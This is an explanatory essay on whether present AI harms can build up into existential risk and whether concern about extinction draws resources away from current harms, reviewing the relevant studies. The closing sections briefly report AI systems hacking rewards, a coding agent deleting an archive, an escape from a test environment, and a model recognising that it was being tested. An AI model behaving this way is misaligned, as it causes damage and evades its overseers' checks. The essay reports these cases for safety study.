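A single agent would have to pass through several difficult stages before people lost control of it permanently. Some researchers argue that a catastrophe could also happen without such an agent, because harms from ordinary AI systems could weaken societies until they could no longer survive a shock or direct their own future. If they are right, ethics researchers and safety researchers may be studying different stages of the same process.

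### From a social media feed to a pandemic

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that current and near-term AI can be an existential risk factor, even without AGI. They borrow the concept from Ord. An existential risk factor is a condition that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead governments to build or use worse weapons.

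One of their pathways starts with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, and ends with a pandemic.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Systems trained to hold attention promote angry and emotional posts | Good: researchers had documented this by 2022 |
| The posts divide people and spread falsehoods | Partial: Russian propagandists used Facebook's feed to gather like-minded users in 2016, but that does not measure how much division the feed caused |
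| People lose trust in governments and health advice | Partial: conspiracy theories about vaccines spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, but distrust has other causes |
| Fewer people isolate, wear masks or accept vaccines in the next pandemic | Plausible: these measures need cooperation, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| The weaker response turns a pandemic into an existential catastrophe | Conjecture: no pandemic has ever done this |

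Findings from recent elections show that other factors mattered more than AI, which is a reason for caution about the middle links in this pathway. But those findings mainly concerned fakes that people made with AI, while this pathway depends on which posts a feed promotes.

An invented example shows how much the last link matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an extremely dangerous pandemic this century. If it happened, it would have a 1% chance of killing everyone if people trusted health advice and a 2% chance if they did not. Lost trust then raises the risk of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that increase amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. A project that undid 1% of the damage would save 8,000 lives in expectation, slightly fewer than the 10,000 that programme A was certain to save. If distrust did not affect the risk of extinction, the project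 would save none of these lives, though it could still prevent many deaths in ordinary epidemics.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also compare their pathways by counting how many sources of existential risk each one affects. AI affects five of their six sources by changing relations between states, mainly through arms races and war, but only one by changing relations between states and citizens, because surveillance could make a lasting repressive regime more likely. They rightly call such comparisons "speculative at best", since one strong effect could matter more than five weak ones. They also set aside most of AI's benefits, including its possible use against these same dangers, so their model cannot show whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

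### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage. The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

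People can underestimate a danger if they assess each harm separately, because harms can interact. In an invented example, a city can survive a long power cut if its hospitals can work on paper or its residents follow emergency instructions. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of power cuts. But if chaos in the hospitals destroys residents' trust in the instructions half the time, both fail in 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Kasirzadeh expects similar interactions between the economy, politics and the military. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

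Her "perfect storm MISTER" scenario is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who have seen years of disinformation resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

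The scenario includes AI systems that maintain and improve themselves, so it goes beyond the systems of 2024, but it does not require a superintelligence.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to expect wider disruption, but it does not show that recovery would be impossible. Connections also let places that escape the worst send food, equipment and skilled people to those hit harder.

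Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity makes her account more realistic, and that researchers could watch for early signs of instability. But she does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and acknowledges that researchers still need to test models of these interactions against history and experiments. Without a threshold, years of stability would not count against the hypothesis, while its supporters could treat every new harm as confirmation, so Popper's objection to claims about superhuman systems applies here too.

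### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose control of its future without collapsing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and this income lets them influence what the economy produces. Governments need skilled workers and taxpayers, so they have reason to provide schools. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order.

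If AI did nearly all this work better and more cheaply, these incentives would weaken. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People as a whole could lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

The best real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states depend less on their citizens and so become less responsive to them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its people heavily. Strong institutions may therefore protect people for some time after the economic reasons for serving them weaken.

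Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than now but have little say in how society develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path from lost jobs to unmet needs, and recommends managing the spread of AI through society and making sure people can still live. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state supported people by taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the state much more than the state depended on them.

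Early economic data might also be falsely reassuring. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete.

The argument requires AI that can outcompete people at almost everything, which is far beyond current systems, but it does not require a hostile superintelligence. Some present behaviour resembles the process on a small scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for "situational disempowerment", such as when relying on a model distorts someone's view of reality. It describes the process in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive. A person who accepts bad advice from a chatbot can still change their mind, so such cases are weak evidence that a whole society would lose control.

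### Would people resist or recover?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for treating people as onlookers. He argues that their accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protests, strikes and new laws. For example, the Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may also absorb job losses better than the United States.

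Jedlička is right that a steady slide towards catastrophe is too simple a picture, but his criticism goes too far in places. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that accumulated harms reduce a society's ability to correct itself. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but think a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress them. The main disagreement is over whether resistance would be stronger than the pressures against it, and nobody has measured either. The example of the Luddites is not encouraging, since Jedlička himself notes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. His alternative is not especially safe either, because he thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

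Another reply, the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of the danger but questions whether it is a separate kind of risk. It argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, someone who appears to be one of its authors agrees that the paper does not fully explain how the process relates to an AI takeover, and suggests that it makes a takeover more likely. Even if the outcome is familiar, the remedy depends on how it comes about. For example, making each AI system obey its owner would not help if the problem were that a few owners had all the power.

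Researchers also disagree about what "existential" means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates existential risks from catastrophic ones, from which people can eventually recover. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using "existential risk" primarily for extinction. A rich population with no say in its future has not suffered an existential catastrophe by their definition, but it may have by the broader one that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take from Ord, if the loss is permanent.

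A loss of political control would be no less serious under a different definition. But the expected-value case for preventing extinction is based on the number of lives, which a loss of political control does not necessarily reduce. A funder would therefore have to judge separately how bad the loss was.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that present harms can combine into severe ones much better than the claim that they can become irreversible.

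### Which present harms gain importance

If present harms can contribute to extinction, funders might care about them only for that reason. On that view, Robert Williams's wrongful arrest would hardly matter, because it barely changed humanity's chance of survival. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this mistake by treating the added risk as "over and above" the harm people already suffer.

Harms that accumulate can deserve attention even if they never threaten extinction. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that individually acceptable AI outputs can cause severe harm through repetition and feedback, and that these risks deserve sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do". It also suggests that people neglect accumulative risks because a single catastrophe is easier to imagine.

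If the causal claim is right, a present harm becomes more important when it spreads, outlasts the fault that caused it, or damages people's ability to deal with other dangers. Suppose a public health agency's chatbot gives false advice about a vaccine. The agency corrects it within a day, but many people stop believing anything the agency publishes and ignore accurate warnings in the next epidemic. This lasting effect of a current system belongs in the neglected upper left of Prunkl and Whittlestone's plot.

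Suppose a town's housing office uses a program that wrongly puts one estate at the bottom of the list for repairs. Staff notice within a month, correct the list and compensate the tenants. The tenants were entitled to better treatment, and preventing the error would have been worthwhile. But the claim that present harms can build up into a catastrophe adds almost nothing to the case for preventing it, because the damage stayed in one place and the office could reverse it.

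The second case would become more like the first if hundreds of towns used the program and their staff no longer knew how to assess repairs without it. A useful test for such dependence, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is whether people could take back the work in practice, not just whether they have the legal right to. Keeping skilled staff and rehearsing a return to manual work would make taking it back easier.

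These standards give more weight to AI that inflames rivalry between states, surveillance that makes opposition impossible, and dependence on AI in power or payment systems. They add little weight to a biased hiring program at one employer, since an audit can find the fault and the employer can replace the software. They would add more if most employers used the same program, because rejected applicants would have few other places to apply. Even then, the strongest reason to audit the program would be the harm to the people it was shutting out of work.

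## Does work on existential risk take attention and resources from present harms?

A research group with funding for only one project has to choose between the hiring audit and the supervision study. The distraction argument makes a larger claim, that attention to existential risk leaves society with less attention or money for the harms AI already causes. Kate Crawford made an early version of the argument in a 2016 article. It became common in 2023, after leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year the subject reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

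Work on existential risk may draw some kinds of attention and resources away from present harms without affecting others. For example, headlines about extinction might leave readers as worried about bias as before, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill might drop a bill on bias to pass one on extinction risk. The effects on public concern, news coverage, money, researchers and regulation therefore each need separate evidence.

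### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects that distract people from the real harms of today's AI. They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether the effect would take anything away from work on present harms.

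| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily: the money could support work on both |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly: academics, politicians and campaigners are prominent too | Doubtful: executives already had power and money | It could |
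| AI companies steer public debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful: companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also played down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | Little sign of it in American policy up to 2024 | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

The argument is weakest on causation. Investment and fear of extinction both rose in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused both. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over debates about regulation, but they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues add that a company would take a risk by using extinction as a distraction, because frightened voters and politicians might demand more regulation immediately.

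These objections show that critics have not proved the argument, but not that it is false. The evidence against it is also thin. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that concern about existential risk may draw attention to other AI risks, but they rely on Google search trends and continued grants to AI ethics organisations, which they themselves call only suggestive evidence. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that tries to reduce extreme risks from technology.

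They also accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms might want engineers to remove biased and toxic text from a model's training data, while someone worried about loss of control might expect this to achieve nothing. A company with a fixed number of engineers then has to choose which concern they work on.

### Headlines and public concern

The best evidence in this debate concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

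Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

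The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on the average rating. The P values in brackets are corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What people rated | First measurement | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
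| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In Study 3, every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

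The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. That range is consistent with a small fall, but not with one of 0.42. However, Study 3 differed from Study 2 in that it had no British participants and its participants rated every statement about each type of outcome, whereas those in Study 2 rated just one.

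The article's title makes a stronger claim than co-author Hoes does in the University of Zurich's announcement. Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. All participants, including the control group, had already lived through the coverage of 2023, so the experiments could measure the effect of five headlines but not the effect of that earlier coverage.

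Work by campaigners also suggests that extinction attracts less public concern than more immediate harms do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They think campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. Several of them work for advocacy and communications groups, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed. Campaigners who took their advice would talk less about extinction and more about jobs, so present harms would take attention from existential risk.

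None of this evidence applies directly to institutions. A respondent can give high ratings to both bias and extinction, but an editor with limited space, a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with limited time cannot prioritize every subject. A few officials could also change a government's agenda without any change in public opinion.

### News coverage, money and researchers

Krakovna (2018) considered media attention, funding and talent separately in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* and found a possible trade-off only for media attention. She thought that alarmist articles about superintelligence had annoyed many AI researchers and led some of them to dismiss the risks without considering the real arguments. She would have been very happy for the media to drop the subject and cover today's systems instead.

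*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, describes much of the media attention since the release of ChatGPT as focused on long-term risks and human extinction. But coverage of present harms can grow even as existential risk takes a larger share of the total. For example, a hypothetical newspaper might go from printing 10 articles a month about AI, eight of them on present harms, to printing 50, with 20 on present harms. Their share would fall from 80% to 40%, but readers would get two and a half times as many articles on present harms.

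Krakovna argued that donors such as the Open Philanthropy Project and Elon Musk were particularly interested in advanced AI and would probably not have paid for other safety work. She compared funding for long-term and near-term work to "two growing pies" with little overlap. The Future of Life Institute's first grant programme also paid for some research on current problems, such as the economic and legal effects of AI.

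That argument holds for donors who would never have funded research on present harms, such as an audit of hiring software. It is weaker for governments, universities and general-purpose foundations, which could fund either type of research. It also dates from a time when both fields were much smaller.

Grants from 2023 show no sudden loss of funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after widespread publicity that spring about the risk of extinction, it gave the organisation $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for Timnit Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million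 for work on current harms, but did not say over what period.

But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these decisions may have come too early to reflect a change in priorities. The Ford Foundation was also committed to this type of work already, and funders without a settled preference would be more likely to reduce their funding.

Krakovna thought so few researchers had moved to advanced AI safety that the effect on other fields was barely noticeable. She also thought advanced AI safety and work on present harms attracted different people, since someone who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to choose algorithmic bias. Her point about motives may still hold, but safety research now employs many more people. A student with no strong preference could choose it for the salary, computing power or prestige, and nobody has measured how many such students would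 otherwise have worked on present harms.

### Summits and legislation

The strongest complaints are about governments. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the risks governments discuss. It reviews 167 papers on foundation models, which are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies adapt for many purposes. It sorts the risks and harms to individuals, society and the natural world into 14 categories. It contrasts this range with two international efforts of 2023, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which it says prioritized technical safety and speculative catastrophes.

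The summit's programme supports part of the complaint. Of its four discussions of risk, three covered subjects related to catastrophe and one covered democracy, rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said that countries and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with current harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and point out that climate summits also give more time to global warming than to the loss of local habitats. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues would disagree, because they think the harms of foundation models also cross borders and need an international response.

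However, in their review they coded only the research papers by type of harm, not the documents from the summit or the G7. To show displacement, they would also have needed to show that governments paid more attention to present harms before existential risk became prominent, or would have done so without it.

Some of these harms would be easy to overlook in any case. People who label training data for low pay, or who live near mines that supply materials for AI hardware, are far from the people who use the finished model. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also blame the gap in attention on corporate interests, geopolitics and unequal power. If these are the main causes, politicians might have neglected low-paid data workers even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

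American policy at the time covered more than the summit did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that it left out smaller, specialised models, which might be just as dangerous.

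Of the cases in this evidence, Newsom's veto comes closest to a government prioritizing present harms over catastrophic ones, but it is a poor example of one concern displacing the other. He also objected that the bill could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, so he might have vetoed it even if he had not received a bill on deepfakes.

### How far apart the two research communities are

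Two studies of published research show how little the AI ethics and AI safety communities work together. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They then linked co-authors and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

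That figure was well above the result when labels were assigned at random, so chance alone doesn't explain the separation. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But there is more overlap than the labels suggest. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists, 27% only safety terms, and 22% only ethics terms.

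Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. However, when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels and left the collaborations unchanged, the figure was 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write papers with many others, not because of the divide between the fields.

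They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the corresponding figure in their table, 88.1%, is for the top 5% of authors. That figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels. They also call the connections fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected authors. The share also fell to zero in a test with shuffled labels and in another with randomly rewired collaborations.

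### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the concerns of both fields). Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high or low engagement and integration.

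| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 (2.0%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 (1.7%) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 (0.9%) |

In compartmentalised coexistence, a paper includes the other field's concerns but does not examine the disagreements. Critical bridging papers address those disagreements and look for problems both fields can work on together. Radical confrontation papers reject the other side's approach, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume AI products work better than they do. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%), while bridging was more common in safety papers (2.14%) than in ethics papers (1.19%).

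The word "disengagement" makes the main result sound more hostile than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from irrelevance. A paper about a faster way to detect errors in image recognition would count as disengaged just because the other field wasn't relevant to it.

GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored the papers from their full text, except for 19 papers that the table leaves out. To check its scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they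 then read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. The original figures are a better test of the model's scores, because the revised ones partly reflect how convincing its explanations were.

The count of 59 bridging papers is therefore uncertain. The model may also have missed some, since a check of 100 disengaged papers could easily fail to reveal an error rate of 2%. At that rate, about 67 more papers would belong in the rare modes. More than 93% of papers would still be disengaged, so the broad result would hold.

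The fields overlap most often on value alignment, which means deciding which values an AI system should follow and training it to follow them. About 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with reward models, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each topic. A bridging paper might use a reward model, a standard tool of safety research, to study whose preferences a chatbot should reflect. Papers in the confrontation group also discuss value alignment but question whether anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into one training target.

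The two fields hardly engage with each other on technical robustness, the ability of a system to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers dealt with robustness to attack, although about 20% of disengaged papers did. Krakovna had named adversarial examples as a problem that mattered to both fields. They may still matter to both, since a defence against altered images can protect people now and later whether or not its inventors mention the other field.

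Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several other problems that both fields study in different ways:

- **Explanations:** ethics researchers ask whether someone whom a system has turned down can understand and challenge the decision, while safety researchers more often study a model's internal workings in order to monitor or control it.
- **Tests:** both doubt that common benchmarks measure what they claim to, but ethics researchers are more interested in fair outcomes and safety researchers in dangerous abilities.
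- **Changed conditions:** when new data differ from the training data, ethics researchers study whether a system becomes less fair, and safety researchers whether it becomes less reliable.
- **Misuse:** research on getting around a model's safeguards now appears in both fields.

Teams working on shared problems may still produce incompatible solutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, so one team could undo another's work even if the two do not compete for money.

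### Separation and displacement

Neither study measured whether work on existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. The amount of collaboration between two research communities doesn't settle this, because both can grow while ignoring each other, or compete for the same grant while working closely together. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument helps to explain the divide, but co-authorship records cannot show why people chose their collaborators. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding, but leave the effects of funding open.

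Differences in training may explain some of the separation. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Those with a technical background tended to place less value on research with human participants, such as interviews and behavioural experiments, and worked across disciplines less often. This was true even though Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two communities together. Researchers who wanted to do such studies complained most about a lack of time, money and access to participants. Bo and colleagues did not ask whether work on existential risk had drawn funding away from these studies.

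To show displacement, researchers would need to estimate how much money and attention would have gone to present harms if existential risk had attracted less. Suppose two similar foundations each spend $10 million a year on present harms, and then one takes up existential risk while the other does not. Three years later, the first spends $12 million a year on present harms and the second spends $18 million. Both have increased their spending, so a before-and-after comparison would show no loss. But if their spending on present harms would otherwise have grown at the same rate, taking up existential risk reduced the first foundation's annual spending on them by $6 million.

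Researchers could make similar comparisons with other resources. They could check whether departments replace people who leave fairness research for alignment. They could also compare how many articles a newspaper publishes on present harms in the weeks before and after a prominent warning about extinction. The same data could show displacement in the opposite direction, for instance if a scandal over deepfakes led a government to cut its research on advanced systems.

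For legislation, some of the data already exist. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a collection of more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents, each scored from 1 to 3 on how fully it covers each of 24 types of risk. The collection includes most federal AI laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020. Researchers could use the scores to test whether documents written after the spring of 2023 cover discrimination or privacy less fully than earlier ones, and whether any decline occurred mainly where legislators had taken up catastrophic risk.

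The collection would still be incomplete, because it usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. A hiring program that discriminates against women may break an employment law that doesn't mention software, so a count of AI laws would understate the protection people already have. The collection also wouldn't cover enforcement. A regulator could move its investigators from hiring software to advanced models without any change in the law, and only its staffing records and case files would show the shift.

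## How have researchers combined both concerns in one agenda?

A laboratory or government can fund several projects within a research programme, so it can try to address both concerns. Some researchers look for problems that occur in current systems and are likely to get worse in later ones. Others divide a programme into short-term and long-term parts, or start from a catastrophe they want to prevent and work back to tests they can run today.

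### Problems that current and future systems share

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain their five problems. The robot causes a harmful side effect when it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to work. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can hack the reward by disabling its own vision. Oversight is hard to scale because the robot's owner has no time to inspect every room closely, so the robot has to learn from rough signs such as visible dirt. While exploring new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Finally, a robot that learned its job in a factory may use cleaning materials that are too harsh for an office.

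People who have never worried about superintelligence would still want robots that cause fewer accidents. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios made discussions of accidents needlessly speculative, but they expected all five problems to matter more as AI systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated surroundings. They therefore looked for general remedies. A programmer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but cannot list everything else it might break. One general remedy is to penalise any difference between the room as the robot leaves it and as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Defining "nothing" is difficult, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that continues.

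Ten years later, all five problems are still open, and some that were once studied in toy examples now occur in commercial products. Early work on side effects used simulations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which an agent has to reach its destination without making changes to its surroundings that it cannot undo. The coding agent that deleted part of the Bengaluru archive caused this kind of side effect in practice. For such agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. This limits the damage even if nobody can define side effects in general.

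Examples of reward hacking have also become more serious, from a boat race to an attack on a company. Amodei and colleagues suggested trip wires as one remedy. Developers would deliberately leave a weakness in a system so that they could stop any agent that exploited it. The researchers warned that a capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it. Some models can now recognise tests. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that Claude 4.6 often said it was in a test when the evaluation company Apollo Research tested it, so Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of alignment.

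Amodei and colleagues suggested making exploration safer by letting agents learn in simulations, or within limits where even the worst action would do little harm. The escape from ExploitGym shows that such limits can fail, although it happened during testing, not training. AI systems also still fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the 2026 experiments with reward models on new data showed.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, extended the approach to large models with unexpected abilities. They chose problems that greater capability would probably make worse, or that seemed likely to become harder during the 2020s, and sorted them into four areas:

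- **Robustness** is the ability to withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise that a stop sign on someone's shirt is not an instruction.
- **Monitoring** means detecting misuse, overconfidence and hidden functions, such as a face-recognition door that an attacker has secretly trained to open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.
- **Alignment** includes getting models to represent human values that are hard to specify.
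- **External safety** means using machine learning to protect the institutions and computers around AI systems, for instance against cyberattacks.

They argued that researchers should start early because about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. The internet's designers did not plan for security, and engineers have spent decades patching it. But the 75% figure comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft, and it is only a loose guide to AI because a company can replace a model much faster than an air force can replace its planes. They also argued that safety methods need time as well as expert review, because experts can miss a flaw for years, as mathematicians did with an early proof of the four-colour theorem. This argument applies more directly to AI.

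Progress in these four areas has been uneven. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, developers now test nearly all their models' capabilities, though with widely varying rigour. Robustness has lagged, since people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological knowledge. External safety has become urgent because new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. That helps defenders only if they can repair the software before attackers use the same models to break into it.

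### Short-term and long-term lists side by side

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists short-term and long-term priorities separately, so it has room for work that matters to only one side, which an agenda limited to shared problems would leave out. The article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Four technical aims appear on both lists, while employment, liability for accidents with self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy have their own entries only on the short-term list.

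| Aim | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: show that a system meets its formal requirements | Prove that a self-driving car's software has certain safety properties | Do the same for a system that modifies itself many times |
| Validity: make sure that meeting the requirements has no unwanted results | Stop a robot vacuum cleaner from dumping its dirt and collecting it again | Teach a powerful system values that nobody can write down in full |
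| Security: prevent manipulation and attack | Detect intruders and malicious software | Build a "container" for a system that may behave harmfully |
| Control: let people correct a system after it starts work | Transfer control safely between a car and its driver | Design a system that will not try to stop people from switching it off |

Some research helps with both present harms and risks from future systems. Better methods for proving that software components work correctly would make cars safer now and could become part of later systems. But self-modifying systems raise a problem that cars do not. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a powerful formal system cannot simply prove that a successor of similar power will reason reliably. Researchers who chose only problems visible in current products would probably have missed this one.

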